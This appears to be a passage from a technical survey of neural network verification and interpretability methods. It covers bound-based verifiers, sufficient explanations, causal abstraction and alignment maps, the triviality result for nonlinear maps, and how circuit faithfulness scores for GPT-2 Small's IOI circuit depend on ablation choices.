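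The size of an explanation depends heavily on how much the other pixels may change. For the digits, raising this limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219. The size also depends on the order in which the tool tries the pixels. Explanations averaged 153 pixels when the tool started with those that affect the output least, and 231 when it went through them in order.

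*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case in which no permitted change to the image can alter the prediction. Every pixel can then be released, and the explanation is empty, even though the network needed the pixels to recognize the image. A sufficient explanation therefore lists the pixels that must stay fixed for the guarantee to hold, and these may be very different from the pixels the network used.

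### Bounds on larger networks

Many of the best current verifiers keep every neuron instead of building a smaller network. They calculate bounds on each neuron's possible values, one layer after another. In the worked example, h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 2, so y is between 0 and 3. This proves y ≤ 3.5, which the merged network could not do.

The bounds become loose in deep networks, partly because simple bounds ignore how neurons vary together. The verifier then divides the problem into cases, such as when a neuron is on and when it is off. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats this as a form of CEGAR and uses spurious counterexamples to choose which neurons to divide on. This process refines the bounds without changing the network's structure.

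Boumazouza and colleagues use such bounds to find sufficient explanations. From the bounds they calculate how much each pixel could contribute to changing the prediction, and they release many pixels at once if their combined contribution is too small to change it. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, their method gave explanations of 322 features in 7 seconds on average. VERIX+, an earlier method that uses exact verification, took 185 seconds and gave explanations of 338 features. On a simpler traffic-sign network, the new method was again much faster, but its explanations were larger (333 features versus 313).

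They also tried a deeper network with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of their method released fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds, with tighter bounds each time, released 476. For the full procedure, which also tests the remaining pixels one at a time, they report an average of 241. The full procedure's explanations are minimal only relative to the bounds, so a more precise verifier might release more pixels.

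The largest network in this year's verification competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). GPT-2 Small, a transformer, is slightly smaller. The 18 queries about the classifier concern whether changing anywhere from one to all of an image's 150,528 input values can lead to a wrong class. The transformers in the competition's dedicated transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers.

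Verification can be hard even for networks of moderate size. Kaulen tested six convolutional networks that had been trained to make robustness easier to prove, using the verifier that later won the competition. With 1,000 seconds per query, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unresolved.

### Does the reduced network explain anything?

The merged network in the worked example computes 4x, although nothing in the original does. The two networks can differ much more than this. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 on one input, while the merged network outputs 6, or 1 after a refinement. These differences don't invalidate a proof that the output stays below, for example, 10, but the merged network would mislead anyone who used it to understand how the original arrives at −6.

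A network that computes ReLU(3x) has one hidden neuron, like the merged network, and matches the original in the worked example on every input, so the merged network's small size does not explain its mismatch with the original. But the ReLU(3x) network still does not describe how the original works. Setting h₁ to zero in the original lowers the output from 3x to 2x, and the ReLU(3x) network has no part that corresponds to h₁. A simplified network can therefore bound the original's output, or reproduce it exactly, without showing the steps that lead to it.

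A successful merge shows that the proof did not depend on the differences between the merged neurons. Elboher and colleagues conclude that networks often contain many neurons that are unnecessary for verification, but they are unnecessary only as separate neurons. In the worked example, h₁ supplies a third of the output, although the proof of y ≤ 5 doesn't need to keep it separate. A merge also doesn't show that two neurons have similar roles, because the method can merge any two of the same class, however different their incoming weights are.

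The classification of neurons as increasing or decreasing is more informative. It describes how parts of the network affect the output, and it holds for any limit the property sets, so the same classification works for y ≤ 5 and y ≤ 3.5. But it depends on which output the property is about, and it applies to the copies rather than the original neurons, since an original neuron may both increase and decrease the output.

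Sufficient explanations provide even less information about mechanisms, because they are defined only by inputs and outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same sufficient explanations, even if they compute those outputs differently. To tell such networks apart, researchers have to change values inside them and compare the effects.

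## What does a causal abstraction preserve?

Researchers use causal abstraction to make this kind of comparison between a network and an algorithm people can understand. The result depends on which changes they allow and which responses they compare.

### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. For example, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that compares two pairs of bits. The variable B₁ is the XNOR of the input bits A₁ and A₂, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ is the XNOR of A₃ and A₄, and the output C is the XNOR of B₁ and B₂, so the circuit outputs 1 if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use a picture version of this task to test whether children and animals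 can compare relations between objects as well as the objects themselves.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If a researcher sets B₂ to 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C then shows only whether A₁ and A₂ are equal.

Now let L be a detailed, low-level model, such as a neural network, and let H be a simpler, high-level one, such as this circuit. Two maps connect them. The map τ translates states of L into states of H, and the map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if

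τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i, where Lᵢ is the low-level model after the intervention and Run gives the values of all its variables. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same high-level state.

Unlike this equation, a *constructive abstraction* requires each of the algorithm's variables to have its own group of variables in the network. The groups do not overlap, and the values in a group determine the value of the corresponding algorithm variable. Some network variables may belong to no group. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, sets out the underlying theory and shows that every constructive abstraction combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable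 into one. Merging values resembles what a model checker does when it groups states.

### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard also hand-build a small network that the XNOR circuit abstracts. It has four inputs, two layers of four ReLU neurons and one output. The first layer's neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). At most one of the first two can be positive, so they add up to a = |x₁ − x₂|. The other two add up to b = |x₃ − x₄|.

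The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up and applies ReLU:

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

In the translation to the circuit, B₁ is 1 if the first two neurons have equal values, B₂ is 1 if the next two do, and C is 1 if y is zero. The second layer belongs to no group. When the inputs are bits, the network gives the right answer in all four cases.

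| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Interventions on the network should also have the same effect as the matching interventions on the circuit. Suppose the input is (0, 0, 0, 1), so only the second pair differs and C is 0. A researcher then gives the first two neurons the values they would have on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. This sets a to 1, so y drops to 0 and C becomes 1. In the circuit, the matching change sets B₁ to 0. Since B₂ is already 0, C becomes 1 there too.

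In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces some internal values with those that another input, the source, would produce.

### Where the match ends

The network accepts any real numbers, not only bits, and the circuit's equality tests extend easily to real numbers. But the two models no longer always agree when the inputs aren't restricted to bits.

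If exactly one of a and b is zero, y is 0.01 times the other, which is positive, as it should be. If neither is zero, both pairs differ and y should be zero. But when a is larger than b, the expression inside the ReLU is a − b − 0.99a − 0.99b, or 0.01a − 1.99b, which is positive whenever a is more than 199 times b. The same holds with a and b exchanged. On the input (0, 200, 0, 1), for example, a is 200, b is 1 and y is 0.01, so the output wrongly indicates that exactly one pair matches.

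The circuit is therefore an abstraction of the network for whole-number inputs from 0 to 199, but not from 0 to 200. Changing the weight moves this limit but doesn't remove it. If the weight is −w instead of −0.99, the network can detect a single differing pair only if w is below 1, and it then fails when one difference is more than (1 + w)/(1 − w) times the other.

Answering every input correctly isn't enough either. Suppose the domain contains small-scale inputs, where every nonzero difference is 1, and large-scale inputs, where it is 1,000. The network answers all of them correctly because a and b are always on the same scale. But an interchange intervention can give the first pair's neurons their values from a large-scale source and leave the second pair's neurons at their values from a small-scale base. If the values within each pair differ, a is now 1,000 and b is 1, so the network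 gives the wrong answer while the circuit gives the right one.

Whether the abstraction holds also depends on which values an intervention may set. Suppose someone sets each of the first two neurons to 5, which no input can do because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The two values are equal, so the translation sets B₁ to 1. If the second pair matches, the circuit outputs 1. But the rest of the network receives a = 10 and b = 0, so y is 0.1 and C is 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid such cases by noting that constructive abstraction concerns interventions constrained by what happens on actual inputs.

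We could respond to the failure at 199 by looking for an algorithm that matches the network on all real numbers. Its variables would have to record how large a and b are, not only whether they are zero. That algorithm would be more accurate, but we couldn't use it to say that the network makes a mistake on (0, 200, 0, 1), because it would make the same one. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this choice for networks that an algorithm almost abstracts, and suggest that the simpler algorithm may sometimes be the better explanation despite being less accurate. In terms of the index, this means tolerating some error in return for a simpler explanation.

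### Testing real networks

A computer can check every interchange intervention when the inputs are bits or a few shapes. Geiger and colleagues use a three-shape version of the task, which has 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of B₁ and B₂. Their code confirms that their handmade network and the algorithm always agree.

For language models, researchers have to test a sample of interchange interventions. They usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. IIA compares only outputs, whereas an exact transformation requires every high-level variable to match. IIA is also an average, while other measures of approximate abstraction use the largest disagreement, which is closer to what a safety proof needs.

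A further problem is that trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an earlier study of a network that had learned the equality task. The study found no groups of neurons that worked as B₁ and B₂, but it did find the XNOR circuit after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing them with a different set of axes. An alignment map is the function that locates an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. Distributed alignment search trains this map to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's after each swap, so it optimizes almost the same quantity that researchers later report as evidence.

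### Abstraction relative to queries

So far, the dependence on interventions and outputs has come from how researchers apply the theory, but Lorenz and Tull build it into their definition. They give every model a set of queries, which describe what people use the model to compute. One query might be the output for given inputs, and another might be the output for given inputs when someone also sets B₁. For each query, translating the inputs and then computing the query with the high-level model must give the same answer as computing it with the low-level model and then translating the result.

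Whether the XNOR circuit abstracts a network can depend on the choice of queries. If the only query is the output for given inputs, the circuit abstracts every network that solves the task, including one that has memorized all 16 combinations of bits. A query about setting B₁ requires the network to have something that a researcher can set with the same effect. A query about setting B₁ and B₂ together requires two such things that can be set independently.

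Unlike a target property, which is true or false, a query has an answer. But the queries still determine which properties carry over from the algorithm to the network, much as the labels do in model checking. Causal abstraction is therefore relative to a class of properties, whereas CEGAR starts from a single property.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger relation that applies to the mechanisms themselves. In its simplest form, each mechanism in the high-level model is equivalent to a specified arrangement of low-level parts, so a researcher could check the account one piece at a time. This comes closer to a property-neutral explanation than matching queries does. They leave for future work the question of how often typical abstractions meet this condition.

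### Causal abstraction and over-approximation

An exact abstraction transfers properties in both directions, as bisimulation does, but only if the property concerns just what τ records, the inputs lie in the domain, and any interventions are permitted.

The equality network shows how much the first restriction excludes. When the inputs are bits, the circuit is enough to prove that y is zero whenever both pairs differ, but not that y never exceeds 1, because C records only whether y is positive.

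An over-approximation can easily prove this second property for a wider range of inputs. Suppose the inputs can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, and we delete the two second-layer neurons with weight −0.99. These neurons can only lower the output, so the smaller network's output, |a − b|, is never less than y. Since a and b are between 0 and 1, |a − b| is at most 1, and so is y. But the smaller network is a poor account of how the original compares pairs. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, both pairs differ and the original correctly outputs 0, while the smaller network outputs 0.5.

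An over-approximation therefore need not be a causal abstraction. But an exact abstraction that covers every input in the domain contains all the network behavior that τ records on that domain.

A high IIA doesn't give this guarantee. With an IIA of 99%, the network and the algorithm disagree in 1% of the tests, and those tests may include a safety violation. Even an IIA of 100% shows agreement only on the sampled tests. A confidence interval can bound how common disagreements are likely to be, but it can't rule them out.

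Geiger and colleagues treat abstract interpretation, a standard way of analyzing programs, as a special case of constructive abstraction. This fits analyses whose abstract steps match the program's steps exactly. Many useful analyses only over-approximate the program, so the abstracted result of running the program is contained in the analysis's result but may not equal it.

### Every algorithm fits every network

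A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. The general definition allows any invertible function, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes causal abstraction almost empty. Any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
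- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activations would make the network produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right output on every input.

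Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if activations are exact real numbers. They concede that the third can fail in theory, because some models may be unable to produce certain tokens.

The proof constructs the alignment map one layer at a time. Since the inputs can be numbered, so can the states that a layer takes on, and a single real number can identify each one. The map can therefore re-code the layer so that every new coordinate identifies the layer's entire state, and with it the input. The proof then assigns one of these coordinates to B₁. That coordinate contains the value of B₁ because it contains all the information in the layer.

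An interchange intervention then replaces this coordinate with the one from a source input, while the other coordinates still identify the base input. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can turn it back into any activations. In the proof, the map turns it into activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm would give. Infinitely many activations lead to each output, so each combination can have different ones, and the map remains invertible.

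The map thus computes the algorithm's answer and passes it to the network, which only has to output it. The construction does not require the network to compute B₁ when it runs on its own.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit in which D₁ tests whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. No variable tests the second pair on its own. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ equals D₂, so an alignment map can define B₂ as whether D₁ equals D₂. After this re-coding, the second circuit becomes the XNOR circuit. Setting B₁ to 1 then means setting D₁ to 1 and rewiring D₂ so that it tests only the second pair. The equation for an exact transformation holds, although many people would deny that the second circuit compares the pairs separately.

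### Perfect scores for untrained models

The theorem shows that suitable alignment maps exist, but not that anyone can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigned variables to individual neurons, the linear maps were generalized rotations, and the nonlinear maps were invertible neural networks.

They first used a small network trained on the equality task, with four numbers in place of each bit. With linear maps, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the equality variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

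The results for language models were more extreme. The task was IOI, as in the study of GPT-2 Small, and the algorithm had a single internal variable recording whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained, randomly initialized models of every size.

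For the largest model, they also tested checkpoints saved during training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including earlier ones. The linear map's IIA followed the model's performance much more closely and came near 100% only at the end of training.

An untrained model doesn't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, because it can't do the task. The assumption is necessary because an alignment map has no effect when nothing is swapped. The method applies the map and then reverses it, which leaves the activations unchanged. An untrained model therefore still gives wrong answers when nothing is swapped, so the algorithm is not an exact abstraction of it. IIA didn't detect this because it measured what happened after swaps.

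Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm was known. The statement "(p and q) or (q and r)" is logically equivalent to "q and (p or r)", so a network can evaluate it either way. They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first version and another to store those of the second. At the layer where the first network stored its results, linear maps gave a near-perfect IIA for the correct algorithm and about 75% for the other. For the second network, the wrong algorithm scored about 65%. With nonlinear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network and both scored perfectly in the second, so IIA no longer showed which algorithm each network had learned.

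### Is prediction the missing test?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and do not try to exclude such maps from the definition. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map makes the two match, because anyone who knows the map can control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they think some true claims of this kind don't explain much. They also point out that the maps can be difficult to find. In the equality experiments, the IIA for one algorithm, which copies the first input before doing anything else, stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited size.

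On this account, an explanation is good because it predicts what a system will do in new situations. If a child uses the XNOR algorithm to solve the equality task with shapes and faces, she should also solve it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A map that works only for the examples used to find it doesn't support such a prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would answer altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

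They concede, however, that the unrestricted definition provides about as much as anyone could want for explaining only one precisely specified input-output behavior of one system at one time. Giving a property-relative explanation over a fixed input domain is close to that case.

The IOI experiments include a test of prediction. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still had a perfect IIA and the linear map a reasonably high one. The maps for the untrained model had apparently been fitted to particular names, while the trained model contained something that also worked for new ones.

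This supports the appeal to prediction, but the test depends heavily on how new the test cases are. In the experiment with two equivalent formulas, nonlinear maps still fitted the wrong algorithm when tested on fresh random numbers. Researchers could separate the untrained model from the trained one only by deliberately changing the kind of input. A researcher using this test therefore has to decide which changes of input an explanation should still hold under, which is again a choice of input domain.

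### Restricting the alignment map

The alternative is to limit the maps themselves, for example to linear ones. Linear maps identified the correct algorithm in the experiment with two formulas, but using them assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe that the relevant features are linear. In other cases, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

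*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers learned features grouped into blocks, each representing one concept, and proves which invertible re-codings preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. These re-codings may transform the coordinates within a block in any invertible way, linear or not. They may also move coordinates to new positions, as long as the researcher keeps track of which concept each coordinate belongs to. Every other invertible re-coding breaks at least one of the abstractions.

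Their simplest example has two bits, x₁ and x₂, each representing a different concept. The re-coding keeps x₂ as y₂ and replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if the two bits differ. To set x₁ to 0, a researcher has to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁ instead of fixing y₁. Finding the value of x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂. The equation for an exact transformation still holds if the interventions are translated too, but the two concepts no longer have separate variables.

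A rule against mixing blocks would exclude the map in the triviality proof, since each of its coordinates contains information about the whole layer. It would also allow nonlinear codes within a block, which a linearity rule would forbid. But Zaghw and colleagues start from an abstraction that already holds and ask when it survives a change of coordinates, so their theorem can't show that the blocks are right or that a block represents the concept assigned to it. Researchers would need separate evidence for both and would have to choose the blocks before searching for a match.

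### Does it help to name a property?

We can rule out the untrained models immediately if we name a target property and check for it in the unaltered network. For example, GPT-2 Small usually ranks the right name first, but an untrained Pythia model does not. Nothing is swapped in this check, so the choice of alignment map can't affect the result.

For networks that do have the property, specifying it doesn't rule out any alignment maps. If the network's entire output matches the algorithm's after every permitted swap, then every property of the output matches too, so requiring a match on only one property admits at least as many maps. The IOI experiments had already narrowed the comparison in this way, by checking only which of the two names in the sentence the model preferred, and untrained models still got perfect scores. Because the check covered only those two names, a perfect score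 also doesn't show whether a model would ever name someone who isn't in the sentence.

Whether the choice of alignment map matters depends on the claim. If an algorithm and a network agree on a safety property for every input in the domain, the property transfers under any alignment map, because the claim involves no interventions. The map does matter for the claim that a model refuses harmful requests *because* it computes a particular variable, or that changing this variable would change its answer, since the map determines what "changing this variable" means. With a linear map of the kind used here, a swap changes the layer's activations only along chosen directions. The map from the triviality proof allows a swap to replace the entire layer with activations chosen to give the desired answer.

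The alignment map therefore belongs in the index, under permitted interventions. Researchers should specify in their claim which family of maps they searched and which inputs supplied the swapped values. If the family is unrestricted, perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is not evidence for one algorithm over another that solves the same task.

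## What do circuit faithfulness scores measure?

A circuit consists of the network's own heads, MLPs and connections, so circuit researchers don't need an alignment map. But to see what a circuit does by itself, they have to switch off everything else. They can do that in many ways, and the faithfulness score depends on which one they choose.

### The formula

The IOI study's 87% is a score called logit difference recovered. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write it as

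100% × (C_correct − C_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

M stands for the full model's logits, and C for the logits after a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. The IOI study's average differences give a score of 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. If the full model favors the right name, a score above 100% means the circuit favors it more strongly, and a negative score means the circuit favors the wrong name.

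The score on a single prompt can differ greatly from the average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the IOI circuit on a prompt in which Brandon and Rachel have fun at a store and Rachel then gives someone a basketball. The full model's logits were 18.98 for Brandon and 15.06 for Rachel, a difference of 3.92. The circuit's logit for Rachel was 20.26. Brandon wasn't among the circuit's top three tokens, and the third had a logit of 13.58, so the circuit's difference was at most 13.58 − 20.26 = −6.68. The score for this prompt is therefore −170% or lower.

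Other studies use other formulas. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtract the result for an empty circuit, in which every component is ablated:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. A score of 0 now means that a circuit does no better than the empty circuit, but the score also depends on the empty circuit's logit difference. Suppose the replacement activations come from prompts with the two names' roles swapped, so that the empty circuit's difference is −3.56. A circuit with a difference of 3.10 would then score 6.66 / 7.12, or 94%, instead of 87%.

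A third kind of score compares all the next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence after every connection has been cut. KL can detect changes that the logit difference does not reflect. If a circuit lowered the logits of both names by 10, it would still recover 100% of the logit difference but almost never output either name.

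### Six choices behind an ablation

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that together define an ablation.

| Choice | Main options | The IOI study's test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features | Attention heads |
| Component | Nodes (everything a part outputs), edges (what one part passes to one later part), or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
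| Value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another input | Average over three-name sentences |
| Token positions | All positions, or only some | Each head kept only at specified positions |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a run on a corrupted prompt | Destroy |
| Set | Change the circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

When Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices.

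The replacement value determines what an ablation removes. Suppose a component's activation is 6 on the current prompt, 5 on average over the reference prompts, and 3 on some other prompt. Zero ablation removes all 6, including whatever the component outputs on every prompt. Mean ablation replaces the 6 with 5, so it removes only what distinguishes this prompt from the average. Resample ablation replaces the 6 with 3, which removes information about this prompt and adds information about the other one.

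That added information can matter a great deal. Miller and colleagues studied a 2.8-billion-parameter model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it answered correctly about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With resample ablation, it answered correctly 0% of the time, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

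What counts as a good result depends on whether researchers ablate or restore activations, and in which components. They can run the model on a normal prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. They can also run it on a corrupted prompt, restore the circuit's normal activations, and check whether the model gives the right answer again. These tests aren't equivalent, because in the second, the restored activations can affect the output through connections outside the circuit, so the circuit gets credit for computation done by other parts of the model.

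### How the 87% changes

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with several combinations of these choices. The original study had defined its circuit by edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Using activations from individual three-name sentences instead of averages gave lower scores, although the drop wasn't statistically significant for edge ablation. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, which might have led researchers to look for a different circuit if they had seen it first.

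Testing edges doesn't always raise a score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five language models for a task in which the model continues a sequence of tokens it has already seen. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of every component that sends a signal in the circuit than when they kept only the circuit's own connections. This is compatible with the IOI results because some connections help the right answer and others hurt it, so removing more of them can raise or lower a score.

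Even with the ablation method fixed, the IOI score depended on details that are easy to overlook. It was higher for sentences that begin "John and Mary" than for those that begin "Mary and John", with John as the giver in both. It also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

The order of averaging and dividing also mattered. The IOI study averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The second method gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

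Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this high because the formula divides the circuit's difference by the full model's. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that scores far above 100% on some prompts and far below it on others.

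### One network and two correct circuits

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit by its edges if it is defined by edges, and at specific positions if it specifies positions. Choosing between zeros, averages and resampled values is harder, and they examined that choice in a network whose workings are fully known.

The network, X-Proportion, is a small transformer compiled from a program. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. One edge runs directly from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the only information the head uses from it is each letter's position in the string.

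The edge carries information about position, which is the same in every string. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activation with the one from another string, so the head still receives the same information and the output doesn't change. The edge is therefore not part of the circuit under resample ablation. Zero ablation removes the position information, which the network depends on, so the edge is part of the circuit under that method.

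This difference had already affected the evaluation of automated methods. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms that all used or approximated resample ablation, but it compared their results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues applied all three to edges and compared the results with the circuit for resample ablation, each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly.

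They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, it helps determine whether working out the position of each letter is part of computing a proportion or something the network can take as given. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only how the model picks the right name once the sentence calls for one. Mueller and colleagues take a similar view of the prompts that supply replacement activations and the formula used as the metric: "Like the counterfactual input, the metric defines the task."

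But the choice of ablation doesn't change how the network works. The compiled program shows that the head gets positions through that edge, and the ablation only affects whether a researcher counts the edge as part of the circuit. A description of what each part of X-Proportion does could therefore be property-neutral, even though the list of parts in "the circuit" is not.

### Declaring what the average covers

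If a score depends on so many choices, researchers could at least state them in a standard form. Asiaee proposes one, called certified interventional fidelity. Every score becomes an average

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input from a declared distribution, I is an intervention from another declared distribution, and Y is the result of one test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The compressed digit classifier that scored 0.990 under light swaps and 0.689 under heavy ones then has two different values of θ. One averages over interventions that swap about 26 of its 256 units at a time, and the other over interventions that swap about 128. The two scores don't conflict, and neither is the network's "real" fidelity.

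Asiaee also calculates the uncertainty in such an average. A standard formula shows that 738 tests are enough to estimate θ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, but researchers often watch the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the results. The more efficient of two versions needed only 64 tests to establish that the digit classifier's fidelity under light swaps was at least 0.90. Under heavy swaps, none of the compressed networks in the comparison reached that threshold.

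Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to cause failures. If they test one kind of intervention twice as often as it occurs in the declared distribution, they count each of those results half as much, so the average still refers to the declared distribution.

Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small. The 3-head circuit scored 0.964 and the 13-head circuit 0.972, each with a margin of about 0.005, so the intervals overlap slightly. The ten extra heads barely changed the score. Does this mean that three heads perform nearly all of the computation, even though the original study needed 26?

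Asiaee's three-head circuit scored 0.964 for faithfulness, but those heads probably don't compute the answer on their own. Asiaee ran the model on corrupted prompts and restored the three heads' activations from a normal run. The heads were name movers, whose output in a normal run already reflects the work of earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring their activations therefore also restores the result of that earlier work. The score shows that the answer passes through these three heads, but the test doesn't require a circuit to include the heads that computed it.

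Asiaee also limits each test result to the range from 0 to 1, which the confidence intervals require, so a result of −170% counts as 0, the same as a circuit that does nothing. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, keeps negative scores because they show that an intervention made the model worse than the corrupted baseline.

The certificate covers only the declared average, and Asiaee notes that it can't guarantee that the metric captures the right notion of a mechanism.

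### When the average hides failures

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that a circuit that is faithful on a distribution of prompts is also faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset of them. This is true if the circuit stays within the tolerance on every prompt. But faithfulness is usually an average, and in that case the claim is false. The Brandon and Rachel prompt is a counterexample.

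That prompt came from a search for the worst cases. For each of three published circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled a million pairs of prompts, each with a normal prompt and a corrupted one that supplied the replacement activations. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions. The table shows the results for pairs matched as in the original datasets, so IOI pairs, for example, differ only in the names.

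| Circuit | Average KL | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Choosing an end year later than the start year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The circuit for predicting years held up well, and even in its ten worst cases the tokens it ranked highest were all acceptable answers. In the ten worst cases listed for IOI, the full model predicted the right name and the circuit predicted the subject. These prompts were ordinary, but in seven of them the gift was a kiss or a necklace, though the dataset has eight possible gifts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. All ten prompts also use the same "had a lot of fun" wording, so the gift may not be the whole explanation.

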